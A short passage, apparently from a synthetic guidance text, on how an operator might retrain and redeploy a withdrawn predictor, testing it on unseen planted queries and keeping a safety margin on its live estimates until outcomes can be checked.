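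An operator who withdraws a predictor may want to retrain it and bring it back. Retraining on the flagged queries could leave the wider bias in place, so the new version should be tested on planted queries the developer has never seen. The safety margin should also keep applying to its live estimates until enough outcomes have arrived to check them.
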